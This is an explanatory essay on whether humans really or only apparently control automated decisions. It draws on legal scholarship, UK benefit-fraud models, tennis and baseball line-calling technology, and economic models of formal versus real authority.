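# Real and apparent human control over automated decisions

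## The question and the background it needs

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which posts stay up on a social network, and whose benefit claim needs a closer look. The term covers systems that take human input as well as systems that take none, according to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers. When a human takes part, outsiders often cannot tell how much that person decides. An official may have considered the case carefully, or the software may simply have added an official's name to its own decision. Legal scholars have also asked whether it matters that a human appears to be in charge, regardless of whether one is.

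Suppose a woman applies to a government agency for a benefit. A computer model compares her claim with past claims, gives it a high score for fraud risk and recommends refusal. A week later she receives a letter, signed by a named official, that reads "I have considered your claim and decided to refuse it." She would receive exactly the same letter whether the official spent half an hour on her file, checked her payslips and agreed with the recommendation, or clicked "confirm" on her claim and ninety others in one morning.

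The case is invented, but its parts are ordinary. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), requests that score as high risk go to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP told Parliament that over three years its staff had reviewed and rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had picked out. A letter can also carry an official's name when nobody has made a decision. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) recounts a case in which the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer a computer-generated letter that seemed to waive most of the interest on a tax debt, and a majority of the Full Federal Court held that nobody had made a decision. The letter was unsigned and bore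 only the Deputy Commissioner's printed name, according to *‘It is a bad look’*, an article in a tax journal.

### Who counts as a human in the loop

In the benefit case, the official is the reviewer, the person who receives the machine's output before it affects anyone. The claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision affects. One person can fill both roles. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019), the law article that posed the question about appearances, gives the example of the pilots in two Boeing 737 Max crashes, who tried to override the flight software and whose own lives depended on it.

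The article also defines a human in the loop. A human is in the loop when a machine first sorts cases and a person then has some meaningful influence over what happens in particular ones. The influence can be modest, such as moving a case up the queue or deciding which cases deserve more of the agency's resources. It can also extend to granting or refusing the benefit, overriding the machine, or choosing how to justify the outcome. The definition requires discretion over individual claims.

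Other writers define a human in the loop differently. Some count only systems that run by themselves and let a person step in when something has obviously gone wrong. Others count everyone involved in the system, including its programmers and designers. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues reject this wide definition because people design every machine, so every loop would have a human in it and the phrase would no longer separate one system from another. They still think design matters. In the benefit case, the engineer who set the score at which a claim counts as risky may have caused more refusals than any official in the building. But the engineer never considered this claimant and could not have made an exception for her. The article is about what happens to a specific person, and the engineer affects her only through a rule that applies to everyone.

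It follows that a reviewer is not automatically a human in the loop. If the agency's rules forbid the official to depart from the model's output, the official has no influence over the claim. It is harder to settle whether an official who could depart from the output but never does has any influence. Being responsible for the machine is not enough either. The Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions in Britain and, as the Counsel article points out, presumes that a human is responsible for operating them. That person could operate the computer correctly without ever having heard of the claimant.

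*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a human *in* the loop, without whom the process yields no output, and a human *on* the loop, who stands outside the process and can stop it or change its output. The 2019 definition covers both positions. This broader definition suits a question about appearances, because the claimant could not tell from her letter which position the official held.

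Writing about human reviewers often discusses automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

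Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's output without forming one's own judgment of the case. The reviewer may be unable to form one or, as Verfassungsblog (2025) suggests, unwilling. Unlike a rubber-stamper, who has not really looked at the case, a radiologist affected by automation bias can study the image for ten minutes and still see what the machine suggested.

### Three questions about the human

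Arguments for keeping a human in the loop often conflate questions that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues separate. One is whether a human improves the results. On this question, they cite a machine learning system that classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the past because doctors gave them much better care, and the system had learned the good outcomes without the reason for them. Relying on it alone would have been disastrous, but it was still useful to doctors who made the final decision.

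Later evidence is less favourable to human involvement. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating something. Combining humans and AI lowered performance when the AI outperformed the humans and improved it otherwise. So the benefits official may well be worth including if she knows things that the model does not, but the accuracy argument for including her probably weakens as models improve. On complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems can already outperform people who have access to those same systems, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in a BMJ journal.

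The question about legitimacy, dignity and other values that do not reduce to accuracy is whether a human is worth having even if she does not improve the results. The 2019 article cites an argument that equality requires decision-makers and decision subjects to be able to trade places. A model cannot do this because, unlike an official, it could never need the benefit itself. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, starts from the idea that people want decisions that others can justify to them and argue about with them. He thinks automated decisions have no place in high-risk settings until machines can deliberate on human terms. On either view, a correct refusal could still fail to give the claimant something she was owed.

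Both of those questions concern what the official does. The third, which is the subject here, is whether it matters that the letter makes a human seem involved, whether or not one was. We can isolate this question by asking whether anything important changes when the official's conduct stays the same, whatever it was, and only the letter differs. One version of the letter has the official's signature at the bottom, and another has a printed line stating that an automated system made the decision. Real and apparent involvement can each be present or absent, which makes four combinations, and the letter misleads in the two where only one is present.

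American law has a precedent for caring about appearances in their own right. Judges must step aside when they are partial or merely look partial. The official justification for the rule about appearances is public faith in the courts, whatever the effect on the case at hand. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use this example to show that it makes sense to ask whether the appearance of human involvement matters in itself, but most of their argument concerns mismatch, where the apparent and actual human roles differ. They argue that mismatch confuses the individual, takes away a real chance to contest the decision, and makes it harder for the public to judge whether it wants the decision automated at all. This leaves open whether the appearance of human involvement has any value when it is accurate, or when nobody will ever discover that it is false.

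The question about appearances also overlaps with the one about legitimacy, and how they relate depends largely on what "legitimacy" means. A convincing signature may be enough to make a decision legitimate if legitimacy means that people accept it. But if legitimacy means that people have good reason to accept the decision, a signature with no judgment behind it adds nothing, even if it reassures them.

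### The human as an assurance in 2026

When the 2019 article appeared, the human in the loop was mainly a topic for scholars of technology and law. By 2026 it had become a standard promise. Policymakers, developers and the organisations that deploy AI have converged on human oversight as a priority, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that in the United States it is fast becoming the default answer to worries about AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation. In Britain, DWP calls the human decision on risky advances its "ultimate safeguard". After reports that the department was testing another model to select existing Universal Credit claims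 for review, a spokesperson promised that staff would always make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Suppliers also use the phrase in their marketing. Wilson and colleagues found that the claim that a human in the loop guarantees oversight and better performance is now so common online that AI-generated search summaries repeat it.

Ordinary customers have become reviewers too. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little direction, stop to ask their users for approval. Mitchell and colleagues argue that almost the whole burden of oversight now falls on those users.

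Doubts about the promise have spread just as quickly. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, examined common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions and judged many of them overly optimistic (EDPS, 2025). In medicine, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a Lancet article, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that human oversight of AI works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. The same problem has caused a political row in Australia, where human assessors collect the data for a tool that sets older people's level of care funding. The assessors could not override the tool, even when people whose health had worsened were given less support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate has passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' judgment instead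 of replacing it.

Wilson and colleagues call the empty use of the phrase "in the loop" humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtue and keeps quiet about the rest. They blame the loop metaphor, which they think confuses being informed with being in control. In early engineering diagrams of remotely supervised machines, sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the moving parts. A longer loop could bring in a human, who received the information and controlled the machine by sending instructions back. In everyday speech, though, a colleague who asks to be kept in the loop wants to hear the news, and nobody normally expects the colleague to act on it. The two senses have merged, so an agency that copies an official into every refusal can call her "in the loop" in the everyday sense, and the public will think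 she controls the decisions.

The paper also argues that decision systems contain no loop at all, because information comes in from many sources and the outcome does not routinely travel back to them. It makes an exception for systems that learn from human feedback as they run, but that feedback trains the machine and does not oversee it. An official who can read a claim and reverse its refusal has control over the decision whether or not the system contains a loop, so this argument matters less than the paper's objection to confusing information with control. That objection holds even if the claim about loops is wrong.

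Their remedy is to ask, wherever the phrase turns up, what effect the human has and what evidence there is of it. A signature on a refusal would not answer either question for the claimant. Some assurances do better. DWP's staff do not see the model's score, so they cannot defer to it. The department also mixes risky requests with a control group and does not tell staff that a model sent them. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, written by a campaign group with good reason to find fault, concluded that the caseworker does appear to determine the outcome. The department still overstates slightly when it promises that there is "always" a human decision, because the same document mentions advance requests that go through automatically. The promise holds for the requests that the model flags, but not for all requests.

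## Two dimensions and four cells

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues set out the four combinations of real and apparent involvement in a table and give each cell a name.

| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A human appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity (a court hearing; a doctor reading a scan with imaging software) | Skeuomorphic humanity (a chatbot that passes for a person) |
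| No human appears to be in the loop | Faux automation (a robot that seems to steer itself while a remote driver steers it) | Full automation (rote enforcement of a minor rule; a lottery) |

In manifest humanity, a person has meaningful influence over particular cases and people can see it. In full automation, nobody has that influence and nobody seems to. In the other two cells, appearance and reality differ. In skeuomorphic humanity, a human seems to influence the decision, but the machine has full control. The name comes from skeuomorphs, which are design features kept from an earlier version of an object after they have lost their function, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Here the leftover feature is a person, or something that resembles one. In faux automation, a machine seems to make the decision, but a person makes it or has a real say in it.

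Manifest humanity covers most traditional adjudication, as well as software that only assists someone whose power to decide is well established, such as a doctor making a diagnosis. The authors think people may accept full automation at two extremes. One is rote enforcement, where the stakes are low, nobody disputes the rule and efficiency matters most. The other is decisions with such high stakes that people want no human judgment about who deserves what. The article cites Perry and Zarsky's work on lotteries in law, which discusses drawing lots to choose the passenger who must go overboard to save the rest, so that nobody has to decide whose life is worth least.

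The article's definition of a human in the loop fits courts awkwardly because it requires a machine to have sorted the cases first, which does not happen in an ordinary trial. The table works better if its columns record only whether a person has meaningful influence over the particular case, even if no machine sorted it first.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues discuss the matching cells only briefly because they expect many areas of automation to stay out of them for the foreseeable future. One reason is that some users dislike the absence of people, even where a machine could do the whole job. Companies and agencies want people to adopt their systems, so they have an incentive to keep up the appearance of human involvement. When Wimbledon dropped its line judges in 2025, the player Karen Khachanov complained that the courts now seemed too big and the players felt lonely (RNZ, 2025). *Putting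 a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports more generally that adding a human increases the uptake of automated decision-making but lowers its accuracy. That finding concerns a human who really takes part, so it supports the prediction by Brennan-Marquez and colleagues only if a convincing imitation would also win people over.

The other reason is that full automation is hard to build. Developers who hope to reach it one day have an incentive to market a partly human system as automated in the meantime. The 2019 paper's example of a task that is easy for people and difficult for computers was understanding words in context. Language models have since made that example out of date, so this reason has probably weakened, but it still applies. Tennis has used automatic line calling for years, and people in a booth still run it.

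### What makes a human appear

Apparent human involvement is what an observer would conclude about a human's role from what the system shows. To apply that definition, we need to know who the observer is and which signs they see.

Some signs of human involvement are stronger evidence than others. A signature suggests that somebody takes responsibility for the decision, but the head of a department can take responsibility for thousands of letters that she has never read. A printed name is even weaker evidence. Someone who reads "we have reviewed your case" will probably suppose that a person looked at it, although "we" could mean the whole organisation and "reviewed" could mean that a program searched a database. The invented benefit letter went further with "I have considered your claim", which means that one particular person thought about the claim and is false if nobody did.

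A human voice can do little to suggest that a person is involved. Siri and Alexa speak like people and tell jokes, but as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues note, the voice comes from a phone or speaker, so hardly anyone thinks a person is answering. Timing can have more effect. Users may distrust an answer that arrives instantly, so designers sometimes add a delay that makes the system seem to deliberate.

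The bottom row of the table combines two different situations. In one, the claimant receives a printed notice that a computer made the decision. In the other, the letter gives no sign either way, so she relies on what she already believes about government offices. Two neighbours could draw opposite conclusions from the same letter, so only the notice puts the decision firmly in the bottom row.

The article is not consistent about whose conclusion counts. It describes manifest humanity as apparent to "users", but skeuomorphic humanity as something that "the public generally perceives". Often this makes no difference, because a claimant and a newspaper reader know about equally little. But other people see more of the system. Suppose that the benefit agency forbids its official to depart from the model's recommendation, so that no human is in the loop:

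- The claimant sees a signature and concludes that the official decided. For her, this is skeuomorphic humanity.
- The official knows that she cannot change anything. For her, it is full automation.
- Her manager sees a log with an employee's number beside every refusal, and may well think that employees are deciding. If he checks the times and finds ninety-one confirmations in one morning, he will probably change his mind.
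- A regulator who has read the agency's internal rules sees full automation.
- A member of the public who has heard only the agency's promise that a human always decides sees skeuomorphic humanity.

These five people disagree about the row but not the column, because whether the official has any influence is a fact about the agency. If the official did have influence, the same differences in what people can see would divide them between manifest humanity and faux automation. A system that handles one kind of case in one way can therefore occupy at most two cells, both in the same column. Any claim about whether a system misleads must also specify which people it concerns.

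Two observers of one phone call can differ in the same way. Google designed Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls, to pause and say "mm-hmm" like a person. Someone who asked it to book a haircut knew that software would make the call, but the hairdresser who answered might not have.

People can be wrong about their own role too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention placebo buttons, which give people the illusion of controlling lift doors or pedestrian crossings. A pedestrian who presses one is both the decision subject and the apparent human in the loop. She may be the only person who is mistaken, since the engineers know the button does nothing. She is unlikely to discover her mistake, because the light eventually changes after she presses the button.

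The article treats the two Boeing 737 Max crashes as a far graver case of the same kind. The pilots were in the loop, "or so, at least, it appeared". The comparison with the button is imperfect, because a disconnected button gives the pedestrian no influence at all, while pilots struggling against flight software may have some influence but not enough. Still, the crashes show why a false belief about one's own control can matter more than a false belief about someone else's. While a pedestrian who is wrong about the button only wastes a press, a pilot may be relying on the override to save the aircraft.

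Lawyers already use the phrase "apparent authority" for something else. In agency law, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, an employee's unauthorised deal can bind her company if the company's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that she had permission. By contrast, an official's signature on an automated refusal may convince the claimant that the official had power over the claim, but it does not give the official that power.

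### One call in four cells

Examples from sport make the table easier to understand, because officials and machines can make the same decision in different ways. In tennis, an official or a machine decides whether a ball landed in or out. In baseball, when the batter does not swing, an official or a machine decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter, and otherwise it is a ball.

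A judge who calls by eye, in front of everyone, belongs to manifest humanity. The French Open still worked this way in 2026. It is played on clay, where the ball leaves a mark. Under the International Tennis Federation's *Rules of Tennis* (2026), a chair umpire who cannot settle a call from the chair may inspect the mark, and the ruling is then final. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that an umpire at that year's tournament did this and ruled a Brazilian player's shot in, while an electronic system on television showed it out. Viewers could see who had made the call, even though they had reason to doubt it.

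Major League Baseball now combines manifest humanity with full automation. The umpire behind home plate calls every pitch, but since the start of the 2026 season the pitcher, catcher or batter has been able to challenge a call by immediately tapping his cap or helmet. Twelve cameras track each pitch, and on a challenge the computer's call replaces the umpire's if they differ. Each team gets two challenges and keeps any that succeed (MLB 2025). In trials during spring training in 2025, teams challenged just over four pitches a game and won about half the time, so the umpire's call stood on nearly every pitch.

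When the machine decides, the crowd knows it, because the umpire announces the challenge and the scoreboard shows the result. The game moves from manifest humanity to full automation for about fifteen seconds, then back. That brief change can decide a game. Baseball Reference's *Robot umpire* describes one between the Orioles and the Rangers in which the umpire called a ball, the catcher appealed, and the reversal struck out the batter and ended the game.

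Now suppose the computer judges every pitch and sends its call to an earpiece, and the umpire announces it with the usual shout and gesture. A spectator who does not know about the earpiece thinks the umpire is judging pitches, but he is only relaying the computer's calls, so this is skeuomorphic humanity. If the umpire may reject a call when the tracking has obviously failed, he regains some influence and the arrangement moves back towards manifest humanity. Baseball has tested robot umpires in its minor leagues since 2019, according to KTVU's *Robot umpires coming to MLB in 2026 under new challenge system* (2025), but under the major-league rules the umpire does more than announce the computer's calls. MLB reports that players strongly preferred a challenge system to having a machine call every pitch.

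Tennis is closer to the earpiece example. The ITF rules make the chair umpire the "final authority on all questions of fact", but at tournaments where players can request an electronic review, the umpire's final decision "will be the outcome of the Electronic Review". The umpire can refuse a late or unreasonable request, but once a review goes ahead, the machine fully determines the decision that the umpire formally makes.

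Elena Rybakina, then ranked second in the world, ran into a similar limit in Madrid in 2026, on a clay court where a machine made the line calls. It counted her opponent's serve as an ace. Rybakina pointed to a mark outside the line and asked the chair umpire to come down and look. *Отново лайнсмени на "Ролан Гарос"*, a Sportal.bg article in Bulgarian on the French Open's line judges, reports that the umpire refused, explaining that she had no right to overrule the computer. The umpire's role was skeuomorphic humanity for a spectator who expected her to have that right, but no longer for Rybakina, who had just learned that she didn't.

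Automated line calls played over a loudspeaker are full automation for most people who hear them. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the 2022 US Open had no line judges left on its courts, and that a recorded voice shouted "Fault" or "Out" immediately after the ball landed. The voice is a skeuomorph in the designer's sense, a remnant of the line judge. But the call is skeuomorphic humanity only if the listener believes that a person judged the ball. A newcomer listening on the radio might believe this, but the players do not. The imitation also caused a practical problem at the 2020 US Open, where the doubles player Bruno Soares could not always tell whether a call came from his own court or the next one, according to Tennishead's *Novak Djokovic states there is “no reason to keep line umpires”* (2020).

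This method has become normal in professional tennis. The WTA, which runs the women's tour, notes that every event on the men's ATP Tour must now use electronic line calling, even on clay. The Australian Open, the US Open and Wimbledon use it too, so the French Open is the only one of the four biggest tournaments that still has line judges.

Some of the people who left the court still make calls from a booth. The ITF (2025) tells officials that the live system "makes all the calls automatically", and the French text of the ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2026) keeps that description. The description is not quite true of foot faults, which a server commits by, for example, stepping on the baseline too early. According to *Working with Electronic Line Calling* (2024), guidance from the LTA, which governs British tennis, a review official watches the server's feet on a screen and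 presses a button to trigger an audible call on the court. A player who hears the call could easily think the cameras had detected the fault. For her, the foot-fault call is faux automation, even though the calls on where the ball lands are automatic.

People in the booth have stepped in on those calls too. At a tournament just before the 2020 US Open, the system called a Venus Williams serve out when it was clearly in, and technicians quickly corrected it, Tennishead reported. The ITF also gives the review official a "Stop-Stop" button to halt a rally over a ball that should have been called out earlier.

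Other work in the booth does not put anyone in the loop. According to the LTA, an operator has to start the tracking and select the correct service box before every serve, and a quick underarm serve can come before the operator is ready. An operator who is too slow can spoil a call, but cannot decide whether the ball was in.

An incident at Wimbledon in 2025 shows the difference. Somebody accidentally switched off the ball tracking for three points of a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, as Fendrich (2025) reported in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*. A shot by Kartal landed well past the baseline, and the system made no call. The person who switched off the tracking had affected the point without judging it. The chair umpire used his judgment and ordered the players to replay the point, although Pavlyuchenkova said he had told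 her that he thought the ball was out. Sally Bolton, the club's chief executive, told reporters that there were "some humans involved" in the system. Hours later the club announced that operators could no longer switch off the tracking by hand. This left people fewer ways to interfere with a call but did not change the foot-fault official's role.

### Degrees of control and mistaken roles

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues admit that their table simplifies both dimensions. A person can have more or less discretion, and the appearance of human involvement can be stronger or weaker. They leave out these gradations to study the general pattern. This is reasonable for a first model, but it requires a yes or no answer for cases that fall in between. An official who may reverse a refusal only when the claimant's name is misspelled has some influence, but whether it is enough to move the agency into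 the left-hand column depends on how one reads "meaningful".

The table also has no place to record a hidden machine, such as the model that DWP does not mention to the caseworkers who decide on risky advances. This case counts as manifest humanity because a human decides and appears to decide, but the caseworkers do not know the full process they are part of.

The paper acknowledges another limit, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a matching cell. People can see correctly that a human is present and still mistake what the human does. Suppose an official counts as a human in the loop only because she can move urgent claims up the queue. A claimant sees the official's name, correctly concludes that a person is involved, and assumes that this person could grant the benefit. The table classes this case as manifest humanity, a match, but there is still a mismatch between the official's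 role and what the claimant believes it to be. As a result, the claimant may use her one phone call to plead with someone who cannot help her.

A chair umpire at Wimbledon has a similarly mixed role. Under the tournament's 2026 rules, players may request video reviews of an umpire's decisions, such as whether an opponent hindered them, as often as they like, but they cannot use the reviews to dispute electronic line calls, according to GB News' *Wimbledon breaks tradition with introduction of new rules ahead of 2026 tournament* (2026). A player who appeals to the umpire about a line call wrongly assumes that the umpire's real authority over other decisions extends to line calls.

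## What it takes for a human to hold the decision

The table's left-hand column is for decisions in which a person has meaningful influence over the particular case, but Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't define "meaningful". A distinction from economics helps to clarify it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often little control over them. The directors may in turn follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

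*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives a much older example. In 1380 China's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to bring all executive power to the throne. This was too much work for one man, so a secretariat formed to draft decisions. The emperor kept the exclusive right to approve a draft or write a new one, but over time the emperor's role shrank to signing the secretariat's drafts.

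Aghion and Tirole explain the gap with a model of a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends one, but the boss always has the right to overrule him. If she has learned enough to judge the projects herself, she picks her own favourite. If she hasn't, she does best to accept his recommendation, because his favourite benefits her on average and a project picked blindly could be a disaster. Suppose she learns enough 30% of the time and he does 90% of the time, independently of each other. She then controls 30% of the decisions and he controls 63%, which is nine-tenths of the rest. In the last 7%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

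The official in the invented benefit case is in the boss's position, and the computer model is her subordinate. The model has no career to advance, but its recommendations can still serve a different aim from hers, such as catching fraud even if that means refusing honest people. If she is allowed to reverse refusals but never knows enough about a claim to disagree, she has formal authority without real authority.

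### The reviewer who never overrules

Suppose this official has confirmed all 4,000 recommendations the model has sent her. The 2019 article supports placing her in either column.

The case for putting her in the left-hand column is that she could have decided otherwise. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe the people in skeuomorphic humanity as lacking any meaningful *ability* to influence the decision, and she has that ability. A claimant who reached her by phone and described a payslip that was not in the model's input might persuade her to change the decision. People can also control a process without interfering in it, as a driving instructor does with a good pupil.

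The argument for the right-hand column is that her ability has made no difference to anyone. The 4,000 claimants got the same letters they would have got if the agency had sent out the model's decisions without her. In a footnote, the article aligns its definition with guidance from European data protection regulators, under which it does not count as human involvement when a person routinely applies a machine's decisions "without any actual influence on the result".

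Her record doesn't show whether she holds the decision. An official who studied all 4,000 files and agreed each time would have the same record, and in Aghion and Tirole's model that official would have real authority, because an informed boss who agrees with a proposal is still choosing it. The two officials differ in what they would do with a bad recommendation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, called tracking. A system tracks a person's reasons if a change in those reasons would change what the system does. The official belongs on the left if good evidence of honesty would change her mind, and so change the letter, even if no such evidence has ever arrived, and on the right if she would have clicked "confirm" anyway. This seems the best reading of "meaningful influence",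 and an agency could test for it by slipping a few plainly wrong recommendations into her queue.

### Gates and switches

Another approach is to look at the person's place in the chain of causes. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop, who must contribute to every output, to a gate, and a human on the loop, who can only interrupt or change a process that runs anyway, to a switch. An official is a gate if each refusal letter waits for her to click "confirm", and a switch if the letters go out at midnight unless she stops them. If she is absent, no letters go out in the first case and all of them go out in the second.

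At level 5 of an established scale of automation, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto before acting. Baum and Laux argue that moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role she has, although on the scale it is only a small increase in automation.

Whether someone is a gate also depends on what counts as the process. In a self-driving car, the driver might be a gate for lane changes, which need her confirmation, and a switch for the route, which the car chooses unless she overrides it. She might be neither for emergency braking, which happens too fast for her to intervene. Likewise, the DWP caseworker is a gate for the advance requests that the model flags, but not for all of them.

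Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is. The official who clicks through ninety-one claims in a morning therefore passes the gate test, because no letter would go out without her, but that is also true of the printer. The test establishes that her sign-off is necessary, not that her judgment affects what is decided. If she would confirm anything, she has no influence on what the letters say.

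Baum and Laux accept this, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for something more demanding. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The official who clicks through everything is a gate who provides no oversight. Someone who watches a system closely and rightly leaves it alone all day does provide oversight, because she would have stopped a bad output. Baum and Laux classify oversight as a switch's job, so an official who must sign every letter and also reads every file carefully has two roles at once. They warn that combining the roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias.

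### Questions that can change the outcome

The gate test does not cover what the person can do to the output, but a test from the theory of computation does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that sometimes pauses during a task to ask a human a question. The question is a "real query" if at least two possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. The option of halting the machine with no output does not count as a difference.

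They sort systems by the number of real queries, using a route planner as their example:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and she can take it or ignore it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the very end. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and she picks one.
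- In involved interaction there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling, then what she needs to bring, then whether anyone is coming with her, and works on the problem between answers. It might end up suggesting the train, or a date closer to the sibling's birthday.

Asking a person more questions does not necessarily involve them more deeply. If the planner always asked the same twenty yes-or-no questions, a single choice from a list of every combination of answers could replace them. Mathematically, this is only slightly stronger than endpoint action. The list would have more than a million entries, so nobody could use it in practice, but most people could answer twenty questions.

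In the benefit case, an official whose screen offers only "confirm refusal" and "stop" is doing trivial monitoring. A third button marked "grant" would turn her job into endpoint action. It makes sense not to count the power to stop as endpoint action here, because a claimant whose refusal is stopped still has no money. It makes less sense for a tenant facing an automated eviction order, who needs someone to stop it. Chiodo and colleagues call stopping the machine a crucial safety role, but "trivial" is a poor name for a veto when the decision subject needs the decision stopped.

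A rubber stamp can pass the real-query test, just as it can pass the gate test. The real-query test depends on the answers a person could give, so an official who never thinks of pressing "grant" still faces a real query every time. Chiodo and colleagues interpret a European case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA in a similar way. On their reading, the system gave a human the final choice, but the court treated it as if it were trivial monitoring. They recommend involved interaction to break the habit of deferring, but warn that many small exchanges can hide shallow engagement.

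They also admit that a designer could cheat. The machine could ask the human what one plus one is, which needs no human judgment. It could also ask for a genuine judgment and then ignore it or do the opposite. Ignoring the answer should fail their definition, since the answer then cannot affect the output, but reversing it passes, even though the human gets the opposite of what she chose.

### What the reviewer needs

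A well-placed reviewer with real options may still be unable to use them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, and argue that oversight is effective only if the person overseeing meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default. She also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. She needs self-control, so that she can choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone supervising a fleet of driverless cars may lose this ability because the job is too dull for any normal person to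 keep paying attention. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues add that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Bad intentions can make oversight ineffective, but they do not stop a person from holding the decision. In one of their examples, a racist who oversees a university admissions system deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, and he still controls who gets in. Indifference, however, can stop a person from holding the decision, because an official who doesn't bother to open the files leaves her power unused and the model's output stands.

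A claimant or a regulator can hardly observe an official's self-control. Some of the signs in Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, are easier to check. Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are automated except for a human rubber stamp, and proposes seven criteria for spotting them:

- Time: the less time the operator has for the task, the more likely it is quasi-automation.
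- Qualification: so is a task for which the operator is poorly qualified.
- Liability: if the operator would bear heavy legal liability for a failure, the organisation may have put her there to take the blame.
- Support: good support, including psychological help for people who handle disturbing material, counts against quasi-automation.
- Adaptation: it is a bad sign if the operator has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve her.
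- Information: she must have everything relevant to making the correct decision.
- Agency: she should have the authority to change the decision and should actually do so regularly.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for explicit tests of a reviewer's power, and includes protection by the organisation, which is missing from Wagner's list. An official who loses part of her bonus whenever she reverses a refusal might not dare to reverse one, even with plenty of time, training and information.

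Wagner's agency criterion is the most direct, but it works only if the machine is often wrong. If a model makes one mistake in a thousand cases, a perfect reviewer will overrule it only that often and look like a rubber stamp. The criterion can also make a bad reviewer look good. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override outputs just to feel needed. A low rate of reversals is a good reason to look more closely at what the reviewer does, but it does not prove that she has no control.

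### A clerk bound by a script

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone and the rules require paper. She has no authority to make an exception, so they class the case as skeuomorphic humanity. Even if no car can be registered without someone at the counter, she lacks causal power over the decision, however well she knows the rules and however much she would like to help.

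The real-query test is harder to apply. The clerk's answer to whether the card is on paper changes the outcome, but any clerk would give the same answer, as they would if asked for one plus one. She reports a fact and the rule determines the outcome from it, which supports placing her in the right-hand column.

Other scripts leave more room for judgment. The Australian assessors who collected data for the care funding tool could not override its result. But they probably had to use judgment in recording how well an old person coped at home, and a different answer might have changed that person's level of funding. To that extent, the assessors could influence the result before the tool produced it.

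In Wagner's border control example, software uses airline booking records and social media data to estimate which passengers are likely to be criminals, and officers decide whom to search. Officers may ignore the software's suggestions in theory, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, partly because the police use each search to test whether the software is right. These officers have formal authority that the motor-vehicle clerk lacks, but little more real authority.

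### An expert who defers for good reason

Suppose a hospital's software reads one kind of scan more accurately than its best radiologist, who knows this and accepts the software's readings. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she resembles the boss who accepts a proposal because she cannot improve on it. Real authority has passed to the software, even though she had good reasons to give it up.

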